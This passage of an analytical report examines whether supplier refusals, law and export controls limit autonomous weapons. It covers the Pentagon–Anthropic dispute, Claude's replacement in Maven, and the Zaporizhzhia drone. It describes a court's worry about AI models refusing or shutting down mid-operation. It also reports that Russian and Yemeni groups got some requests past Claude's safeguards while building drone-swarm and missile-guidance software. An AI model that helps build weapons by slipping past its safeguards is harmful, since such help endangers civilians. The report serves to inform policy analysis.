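However, two hours is much longer than a shell's flight, and circumstances can change. Attackers have a continuing duty to call off a strike, if they practically can, once they learn that the target is not military or that civilian losses would be excessive. An army could not escape this duty merely by choosing a munition without a radio. The ICRC therefore says that instructions issued beforehand are not sufficient precautions by themselves. The law may require a commander to use a weapon that allows someone to intervene if this is feasible and would reduce the danger to civilians.

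This leaves a disagreement about jamming. If the enemy can cut every link, human intervention after launch may not be feasible, and the commander has to rely on the judgment made at launch. The ICRC would accept this over an empty sea, but in a town it would forbid the weapon from searching for human targets even if remote control had become impossible.

### Public opinion in nine countries

Campaigners often say that the public opposes killer robots. Jungherr and colleagues tested this with an online survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between late January and early March 2026. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were non-lethal, such as finding supply routes in satellite images. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting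 attack options during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

The autonomous defence system scored lowest in every country. The table shows average ratings for that system and for identifying air-strike targets, followed by average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. All three use a scale from 1 to 7.

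| Country | Identifying air-strike targets | Autonomous defence system | "Never" without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

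People evidently distinguish autonomous killing from other uses, but the average fell below the midpoint only in Britain. The same respondents agreed strongly with the general principle, even in China and Taiwan. They may have objected less when the machine was defending someone, or they may have found "never" easier to endorse as a principle than to apply to a specific use.

Moral opposition to lethal autonomy did not predict views of military AI as a whole. Ratings of the autonomous defence system were 0.17 points lower for each standard deviation increase in this opposition, and 0.74 points higher for each standard deviation increase in belief in AI's benefits. Public opinion therefore offers some support for a narrow rule on autonomous weapons, but not for extending it to software that recommends targets.

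The averages may overstate approval. In France, 28.5% of respondents answered "cannot assess" to all six questions, compared with 6.6% in China, and people with stronger moral objections were more likely to give no rating at all. The sample also excluded countries at war, such as Ukraine. Jungherr and colleagues did not specify whether the "enemy units" were vehicles or people, so their results do not show whether the public would support the ICRC's ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

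## Whether a military refused by one supplier goes without

A company's refusal, unlike a treaty, makes autonomous attacks rarer only if the military cannot get the same capability elsewhere. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the best-documented test so far. The Pentagon kept using Claude after the break, and by October 2026, about seven months later, it had moved its work to other companies' models.

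### From the contract to the ultimatum

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 in connection with military operations, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms banned lethal autonomous warfare throughout, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had not regarded the usage restrictions as a security risk.

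Before the dispute, Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use (Kapoor, 2026, *US court suspends Pentagon sanctions against Anthropic*). A refusal should have been most likely to work then, because the Pentagon had no second supplier ready.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction, but Anthropic kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft wording from December to early March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

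Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat is hard to reconcile with his remark about other vendors, because a buyer that could replace Claude at once would not need to force Anthropic to supply it. Hegseth may have been less sure of the alternatives than he sounded.

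Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that already relied on it, like the Pentagon, six months to stop. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to the Associated Press report *Judge* (Huamani, 2026).

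The formal designation followed on 3 March under two statutes. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here", but they never reached a deal. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because only the federal appeals court in Washington can review designations under one of the statutes. Judge Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's punitive measures on 26 March, but her order, Lin (2026), stated that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could lawfully switch to other providers.

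On 8 April, the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage military procurement during a war.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation did not fit section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael insisted afterwards that Anthropic was still a designated risk, the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain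 risk’ despite court ruling*. This was true of the designation that Lin had no power to review.

On 25 September the Washington court upheld that designation by two votes to one, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Act covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the judges disagreed about whether manipulation requires bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association, explains that the majority read the word as meaning only to arrange, operate or control skilfully. On that reading, the court had to consider what Anthropic did, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly.

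The difference in wording explains only part of the split, because the courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's support for regulating AI. Judge Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted the same term for two years, and that Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "arrogance" and rhetoric. The Pentagon would probably have replaced any supplier that insisted on the term, but it is much less clear that it would have called a less outspoken company a danger to national security.

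In the opinion, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority also took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. A model that had learned in training to refuse certain tasks could do this even without a kill switch.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. The Pentagon can replace Claude whichever side wins. The litigation will decide whether the Pentagon may also exclude Anthropic from its contractors' work, which affects how much the next company would risk by refusing.

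### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Replacing Claude took longer than the Pentagon had planned. In early June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and that the Maven targeting system had moved "months ago". He expected to finish by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of a BBC report, confirmed on 6 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The Pentagon had missed its August target because so many systems contained the model.

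Claude therefore stayed in Maven after the ban. The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, and Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time of the strike on the school at Minab. Michael did not say when Maven switched. If the Pentagon was still testing replacements in June, Claude may have helped to process targets for three months or more after Trump's order. Hegseth had demanded up to six months of continued service during a transition, and Amodei had offered to provide it.

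Michael said the models people were using in Maven were ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. In a television interview on 11 October, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, gave a longer list for the Pentagon as a whole: xAI, OpenAI, Google and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that Claude had "already been replaced", with no operational impact. The replacements came on looser terms, since xAI, OpenAI and Google had all accepted any lawful use. According to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026), Michael wanted software for all lawful purposes "in an unconstrained way" and suggested that the free market and talks with industry could deal with any harms.

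Both men have reasons to describe the change as easy. Palantir sells Maven and profits if customers believe they can swap models freely, and Michael led the negotiations that failed. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Neither remark concerns how often the models recommend a wrong target, and the Pentagon has published no error rates for Claude or its successors. Users could easily like a model that ranks targets faster even if it mistakes more tractors for guns.

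The government still wanted Anthropic for at least one kind of work. Lin's ruling cites news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos, whose strength was cybersecurity. Officials were still discussing its use with the company in August. An agency can easily do without a supplier whose rivals are about as good, but it may keep dealing with one it has denounced if that supplier's product is clearly better.

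The dispute also provides only limited evidence about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replaced Claude mainly in intelligence analysis, planning and targeting software, which Anthropic had been willing to support. There is no public evidence that Claude or any of its replacements has ever selected and attacked targets by itself. The refusal therefore did not interrupt a known autonomous weapons programme, and nobody outside the Pentagon can say whether it delayed a planned one. The Directive's retesting rules make a delay more likely in weapons than in office software.

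The Pentagon also had a strong incentive to avoid any gap in its targeting software. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and that one person can now do it in four hours. If the 50 worked ten eight-hour days, that is a cut from 4,000 hours of labour to four. Even if the real saving is a tenth as large, few commanders would give it up because one company had objected to a different use.

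### Project Maven after Google

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 showed that a military AI programme could continue after losing its supplier. The Pentagon had started Maven in 2017 to identify vehicles and other objects in drone video using machine learning. Several thousand Google employees signed a protest letter after learning of the company's involvement, and in June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

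The Pentagon had nine months to find other contractors, and several, including Palantir, continued the work. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five major military commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By then Maven had grown from a tool for labelling video into the kind of targeting system that many of the protesters had feared.

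Maven might have grown faster with Google's engineers. Nobody has published an estimate of any delay, and a few months lost in 2019 would be hard to detect in a programme that took years to reach most of its users. The clearest effect was on Google, which kept its pledge not to build AI for weapons for almost seven years and later became one of the suppliers that replaced Anthropic.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

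Microsoft's Israeli military customer moved even faster. In August 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic eavesdropping unit, was storing a vast number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit had used the calls to help prepare air strikes in Gaza. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and on 25 September, after a review, the company announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

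By then, according to The Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved the data out of Microsoft's European data centre, within days of the first report. The newspaper's sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity.

The case concerns surveillance rather than weapons that choose their own targets, but the recordings could help the military find and identify people to attack. Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft could switch off its services because they ran in its own data centres, but this did not stop the customer, which had copied its data elsewhere. The Guardian later reported that Israel's 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon bars them from suspending service even if a use breaks their terms. A government that expects a supplier to refuse can therefore try to prevent this in the contract.

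In all three cases the military had time to prepare. Google let its contract run out, Anthropic kept supplying Claude during the changeover, and journalists alerted Unit 8200 weeks before Microsoft acted. The more notice a supplier gives, the less its departure delays the military. A supplier that cut off its product overnight might cause a real gap, but it would also confirm the Pentagon's fears about depending on suppliers.

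### When a delay saves lives

A short calculation shows when a refusal would reduce wrongful strikes even though the military finds a substitute. All its numbers are invented. Suppose an armed force wants a model to choose the targets for 1,000 strikes a month, and the supplier of the model it prefers refuses. Over a period of T months, the refusal delays autonomy by d months, after which the force uses a substitute. People choose the targets during the delay. If the number of strikes per month stays the same, refusal lowers the number of wrongful strikes only if

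d × (human error rate) + (T − d) × (substitute's error rate) < T × (refused model's error rate)

Let T be 24 months and d be six months. If 2% of the refused model's attacks would be wrongful, it would have made 480 wrongful strikes in 24,000 attacks. The table shows what happens if the supplier refuses. In the first two rows, the force carries out none of these strikes during the delay, so the first term is zero.

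| During the six-month delay | Substitute's error rate | Wrongful strikes in 24 months | Compared with no refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strikes | 3% | 540 | 60 more |
| No strikes | 2.5% | 450 | 30 fewer |
| People strike, with 2% error | 2.5% | 570 | 90 more |
| People strike, with 1% error | 2.5% | 510 | 30 more |

Autonomous decisions fall by 6,000 in every row, from 24,000 to 18,000. Wrongful strikes fall in only one of the four.

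The same condition can be rearranged to separate what the refusal saves from what it costs:

d × (refused model's rate − human rate) > (T − d) × (substitute's rate − refused model's rate)

Refusal saves lives if the gain from having people choose targets during the delay before a substitute arrives is greater than the loss from using a worse model afterwards. If people make as many mistakes as the refused model, the delay saves nobody, and refusal helps only if the substitute is better than the refused model. If people err 1% of the time and the substitute errs 2.5% of the time, the delay has to last more than eight months for the refusal to save lives.

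In these figures, the refused model errs as often as people do or slightly more often. Suppose instead that today's models are as unreliable as Anthropic believes, and that the refused model errs 10% of the time, the substitute 12% and people 2%. The refused model would then make 2,400 wrongful strikes in two years. A six-month delay would reduce the total to 2,280, even though the substitute is worse. A short delay is therefore more useful if Anthropic is right about the technology, and may do harm if the technology is already as good as Arkin hopes it will become.

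The calculation leaves out the harm of not striking. This makes refusal look better than it should in the rows without strikes, because an artillery battery that nobody attacks may go on shelling a town. The calculation also holds the error rates fixed, although models improve quickly. Michael said that the leading company changes every month, or perhaps every week. A substitute that arrives six months later may be more accurate than the model the military first asked for, in which case waiting would reduce wrongful strikes even if the supplier refused for a bad reason.

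For Maven, the delay was effectively zero because Claude stayed in use until its replacement was ready. The condition then depends only on whether the new models make fewer mistakes than Claude did, which the public cannot check. For autonomous weapons, outsiders know neither the delay nor any of the error rates.

### Norms, joint refusal and retaliation

The calculation assumes that one supplier's refusal does not change how other suppliers behave. If a norm of refusal spreads, each further refusal lengthens the delay or makes the military accept conditions such as stricter testing, which could lower the substitute's error rate. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers still signed with the Pentagon. A norm that depends on each company's management can also disappear, as Google's pledge did.

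If every leading supplier refused together, the delay could last the whole 24 months. The force would then make no autonomous decisions with their models, and the number of wrongful strikes would depend only on how often people erred. At a human error rate of 2%, there would be 480 wrongful strikes, as many as the refused model would have made. There would be 240 at 1% and 960 at 4%. Joint refusal therefore reliably keeps machines from choosing targets, but it reduces wrongful deaths only if people make fewer errors than the model would have, or if the force attacks less often when people choose the targets.

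A joint refusal by suppliers would be hard to organise. One large supplier that did not join could take all the business, and xAI has shown no reluctance to sell. Competitors who openly agreed not to supply a customer might also face an antitrust case. Even if every supplier refused, the Pentagon could keep running open-weight models, such as Nemotron, that it had already downloaded.

The government's response to Anthropic has made another refusal less likely. Judge Lin accepted unrebutted evidence that, if the measures took full effect, the company would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. One partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, which does not deal with weapons.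 Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process.

CCIA argues that the September ruling extends this risk to any contractor with licence terms the Pentagon dislikes. Henderson similarly wrote in her dissent that, on the majority's reading, a company becomes a certain source of manipulation once it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA is a trade association with an interest in stressing the danger to its members, and a future court may read the ruling more narrowly. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to warn it that a usage policy could cost it far more than the contract in question.

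The Pentagon also now buys AI from several companies. Michael called its earlier reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. If OpenAI refused a use next year, the staff running Maven could switch to a model they already had. The next supplier to refuse would probably delay the Pentagon less than Anthropic did, and would risk more than Anthropic did when it entered the negotiations.

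Retaliation did not ruin Anthropic, however. Government lawyers argued in Lin's court that the company still spoke freely, had kept its federal contracts and had risen in value. Lin attributed this to her injunction, which had kept the harshest measures from taking effect. Anthropic also had many customers outside government. A start-up that earned most of its money from the Pentagon could not rely on other customers, and would have to decide whether to refuse before it knew whether a court would protect it.

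## Which kinds of AI autonomous weapons need

The models that the Pentagon swapped in Maven run on data-centre chips, while a drone diving at a tank relies on software small enough to run on a cheap circuit board. A company that withholds a large language model may therefore not be withholding the software that lets a weapon choose its own target. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that debates about "military AI" group together very different systems, even though a criticism of one often does not apply to another.

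### Three kinds of AI

A vision model on a drone turns camera images into labels, positions and confidence scores, such as "tank" with a score of 0.91. Engineers train it on labelled pictures of the things it should find. It may have only a few million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and it cannot plan a mission or explain its choice. The maker of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile trained its model on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals less than ten hours of film, and ask whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill people. The comparison is a little unfair because well-chosen stills vary more than continuous film, but the number of images does not show how varied they are.

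Navigation and coordination software works out where a drone is and where it should go. Much of it is ordinary control engineering. If the enemy jams satellite signals, the software can compare the ground below with stored images or estimate the drone's position from its motion. In a swarm, the software also divides the work so that two drones do not attack the same tank, and it needs rules for a drone that loses contact with the rest. Wood and colleagues warn that a swarm's "reasoning" may be so alien that people can neither supervise it at the time nor easily correct it afterwards.

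A large language model reads and writes text, and often interprets images. It can summarise intelligence reports, draft a plan, rank possible targets, write code, or turn an officer's order into instructions for a machine. A model with a trillion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory, even at one byte per parameter. Computer modules that cost a few hundred dollars have at most about 16 gigabytes. Models with a few billion parameters fit on such a module but are much less capable.

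| | Vision model on a drone | Navigation and coordination software | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Recognising and following a target | Finding the way, sharing out targets | Analysis, planning, recommending targets, writing code |
| Computing power | A module costing a few hundred dollars | The same module or a simpler one | Data-centre chips |
| Connection | None | None for one drone, usually short-range radio for a swarm | Usually a link to a server |
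| Time available | A fraction of a second | A fraction of a second for steering, longer for sharing out targets | Seconds to hours |

Large language models are too slow to steer a drone's final dive. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a simulation of such an attack, which starts 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone would cover that distance in 11 to 16 seconds. A language model that took three seconds to answer could send about four or five instructions in that time, and a car driving at 50 kilometres an hour would move about 40 metres between instructions. A vision model working at ten frames a second could correct the course more than a hundred times.

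### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Jamming is the main reason both armies in Ukraine want this software. A pilot flies a small attack drone by watching its video feed, and the last few hundred metres are the hardest because jammers may cut the feed and the target moves quickly across the screen. With terminal guidance, which current Ukrainian drones use, the operator locks onto a target and the onboard vision and control software flies the rest of the way. TAF Drones, a Ukrainian manufacturer, sells a "Last Mile module" that it advertises as working even after the link fails.

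Ukraine used terminal guidance in Operation Spiderweb on 1 June 2025, when 117 drones attacked Russian airbases that house long-range bombers. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, explains that people chose the targets, but a drone could finish its attack on its own once it had locked on. These semi-autonomous drones are the best-documented use of AI in weapons by either side in the war, and they don't need a frontier model on board.

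The software's effect is hard to determine. CIA director John Ratcliffe credited Ukraine's AI-guided drones with cutting the average Russian recruit's survival time on the battlefield to 20 or 30 minutes, according to *CIA Director* (Dubovyk, 2026). That is one official's claim, and it does not separate the effect of AI guidance from the effect of using many drones.

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

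On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone flying in a group of about six exploded at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts believe the drone picked its final target by itself.

The experts found that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of them was transmitting. The drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The Russians had not encrypted the computer in the drone that struck the city, so the experts could see the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code showing which kinds of target it would attack. They think an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a gas station, where it looks for something it recognises, such as a propane tank.

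The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody steered the drones at the end. There is less independent evidence about what the software chose. Ukrainian officials, who represent one side in the war, showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. But Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the attack, and believes Russia has been testing such drones over the city since May.

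Even if the experts are right about the software, it is debatable who selected the target. As with the scattered tank formation, the answer depends on what counts as the target. If it was the gas station, a person selected it and the drone only chose which part to hit. If it was a particular propane tank, the drone selected it.

The deaths also had little to do with the software's accuracy. The drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, spraying shrapnel, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), so it could have killed the same three people even if it had recognised propane tanks perfectly. Whoever sent explosives to a gas station in a city had already made the most dangerous decision.

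No supplier of frontier models could have prevented the attack by refusing to sell. Dubow (2026), in the Moscow Times opinion article *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, argues that Russia was able to develop the drone despite lagging in frontier models because it invested heavily in narrower uses of AI. The essential hardware was an American minicomputer that is not sold in Russia but is available through resellers (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*).

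Ukraine is running its own tests in occupied Crimea of AI that selects targets independently, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza found no reports of deaths from these tests. Both countries routinely use terminal guidance, but their drones that choose their own targets appear to be in combat trials.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

An earlier candidate for the first autonomous attack on people is much less certain. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that government forces backed by Turkey had pursued retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar the year before. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, among the weapons that had hunted them down. It called these munitions lethal autonomous weapons and said they were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, a "fire, forget and find" capability.

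The panel did not say that a drone had decided by itself to kill someone, though many newspapers took it that way. It described what the weapon could do, but did not explain how it knew which mode the operators had used, and it did not attribute any particular death to a Kargu-2. The manufacturer insists that a person directs the strikes, but that claim is no better supported, since the company was not flying the drones. A weapon advertised with autonomous functions was probably in a war zone in 2020, but it is unclear whether anyone used those functions.

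The fighting took place more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If a Kargu-2 did choose its own target, it used a kind of image recognition that many companies and universities could already build.

### New programmes and prototypes

The largest recent US programmes aim to field many more uncrewed machines, which do not have to choose their own targets. The Pentagon launched Replicator in 2023 to field thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025. According to Project Ploughshares, reports suggest the programme had delivered hundreds by then.

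Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to unite the Pentagon's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials intend to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027. Each military service will add its own command beneath it, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). Congress would have to authorise the new headquarters, although the officials behind the memo noted that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if it does not.

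Despite its name, the command's approved mission concerns producing cheap unmanned equipment in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange". It does not specify how autonomous the equipment should be or which AI it should use. The command may well lead to more autonomous weapons, but its creation is not evidence that the United States has fielded new ones.

A language model comes closest to directing weapons in the Pentagon's $100 million contest for voice-controlled swarms, which Google left in February. If an officer said, "Search the woods east of the river for artillery, and stay away from the village," a language model could turn the order into map coordinates, a type of target and a forbidden zone. Coordination software would then divide up the woods, and a vision model on each drone would look for guns. If the language model put the village on the wrong side of the river, the mistake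 would affect every drone. But the language model would finish its work before any drone found a target, and a commander could check the map before launch. The Pentagon wants such a system, but the contest is for prototypes, so it isn't evidence that the Pentagon already has one.

Software can conduct a whole engagement without a language model. The German company Helsing had its Centaur system fly a Gripen fighter, with a human aboard to supervise, in simulated combat against a piloted one. Centaur learned through trial and error in virtual air battles, a method called reinforcement learning. According to Project Ploughshares, China has also tested swarms and shown a large "mothership" drone meant to carry 100 smaller ones. These tests and displays show an intention to build such weapons, but provide little evidence of how they would perform in a war.

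### Large models as weapons engineers

Large language models do contribute to autonomy by writing the software that runs on the weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a small group of Russian freelancers who started using Claude in mid-May 2026 to build software for a swarm of attack drones. They trained a vision model on combat footage from Ukraine to label what it detected as "enemy" or "friendly". A small language model on each drone would choose between attacking, observing and returning to base. It could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval.

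The group tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic found no sign that the drones had flown in combat, and it could not verify the group's claim to have funding from Russia's defence ministry. Still, the group was trying to build an autonomous weapon system with help from Claude, a frontier model that did not need to run on the drones.

Anthropic could see what these customers were doing, which it could not do on the Pentagon's classified networks. It banned the accounts it could link to the group, but Claude had been saving code into the group's files, and a ban does not delete them. In another case, a group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its test of a guided rocket apparently failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had built a set of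 simulation tools that worked offline without Claude.

These accounts come from Anthropic, which benefits from showing that its monitoring works, and outsiders cannot inspect the conversations. Anthropic does admit that its safeguards let through some of the Yemeni group's requests. The danger has also grown quickly. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that a year earlier the models "just wouldn't be as good" at optimising software for a drone or missile.

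### Open-weight models

How much open-weight models weaken supplier restrictions depends on how good they are. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The American gap may matter more to the Pentagon, which is unlikely to trust a Chinese model with classified work.

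Anthropic's researchers compared an earlier version, Kimi K3, with several Claude models on tasks closer to war. Some tasks involved locating people from photographs or posts. In others, the models wrote flight software for a simulated drone and improved it after each test flight.

| Task | Best Claude model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Locating a photograph (median error) | 37 km | 385 km |
| Locating a person's home from a week of posts (median error) | 20.1 km | 26.4 km |
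| Hitting a parked, brightly coloured car | 80% | 15% |
| Hitting a car moving at road speed | 47% | 1.6% |
| Dropping a payload within 5 m of a still target | Nearly 100% | 83% |
| Dropping a payload within 5 m of a moving target | 77% | 53% |

Kimi K3 was nearly as good as a closed model at working out where people lived from what they wrote, but far worse at writing software to hit a vehicle. It also relied on false satellite signals, and its drones ended up more than 100 metres from their destination. On these results, refusing access to a closed model would hinder a weapons developer more than an intelligence analyst.

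The guidance results probably exaggerate that disadvantage, because all the models wrote their own tracking software from scratch, whereas a real engineer can buy or download a tracker that already works. The closed models also did poorly against realistic targets. The best of them hit a drab-coloured car on only 8% of its flights, and none reliably hit a camouflaged one. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in warnings about open ones, but it also warned against mistaking the gap between the two for safety.

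Less is known about how armed forces use open-weight models, although the Pentagon's replacements for Claude include one, Nemotron. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Sciences, had adapted Meta's Llama into a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no way to take the model back. A year later Reuters reported that Norinco, a state-owned Chinese arms manufacturer, had unveiled a combat-support vehicle that used the open-weight model DeepSeek, though the unveiling does not establish that soldiers use the vehicle.

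Anthropic also caught a user in China, with apparent links to the same academy, building software to plan attacks on air defences. The software ranked radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability, and its default scenario came to include 12 targets in Taiwan. The user had connected it to a second model running on an internal network. Anthropic did not name that model, and it may or may not have been open-weight. Closing the Claude accounts would not have stopped it from running. These examples all involve analysis, planning or support, and none shows an open-weight language model choosing a target and attacking it.

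### What a restriction can reach

At present, restricting frontier models mainly affects finding, fixing and choosing targets before launch, and assessing the damage afterwards. The weapon itself usually handles tracking and engagement, using software that frontier developers don't supply. If the drone unit hunting artillery lost access to Claude, its analysts might take longer to find the gun, but the drone would lock onto it just as well.

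Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare therefore covers the step where an army needs Claude least. Anthropic permits the use of Claude for intelligence analysis and planning, and withdrawing it from that work would have more effect, at least until the army had a substitute. Refusing to help write weapons software would affect autonomy more directly, but only for developers who still need the help.

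This could change if large models came to direct weapons, for example by assigning targets to a swarm from a distant server. A supplier or cloud company could then refuse to run the model, and the refusal would matter if no open-weight model was good enough. Jamming limits how far an army could rely on a distant server, so the army might instead put the model on a ship, a large aircraft or a truck near the front. Palantir has already delivered two Titan trucks to the US Army and advertises them as supporting AI targeting without a cloud connection. OpenAI's cloud-only rule would keep its models out of such vehicles, but an open-weight model could take their place.

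The Russian freelancers chose a small language model that fits on the drone. If models of that size become good enough to direct an attack, suppliers of large models will have even less control over whether weapons are autonomous than they have now. They could still affect how well autonomous weapons choose targets. A vision model trained on pictures of tanks may not recognise that a tank's crew is surrendering, while a larger model with broader knowledge of the world might. If careful testing showed that the larger model did this reliably, withholding it could leave an army using a weapon that is worse at recognising surrender.

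## Whether export controls limit autonomy in weapons

Ukrainian experts found Nvidia's Jetson minicomputers in the drones over Zaporizhzhia, although Nvidia does not sell them in Russia and American rules forbid anyone to send them there. An export control ought to be harder to evade than a supplier's restriction, because it applies to every company in the exporting country and the government can prosecute violators. But governments designed the main controls to slow the spread of missiles, keep arms from certain recipients or hold back a rival's computing industry, so any effect on autonomous weapons is a by-product.

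### Range, payload and endurance

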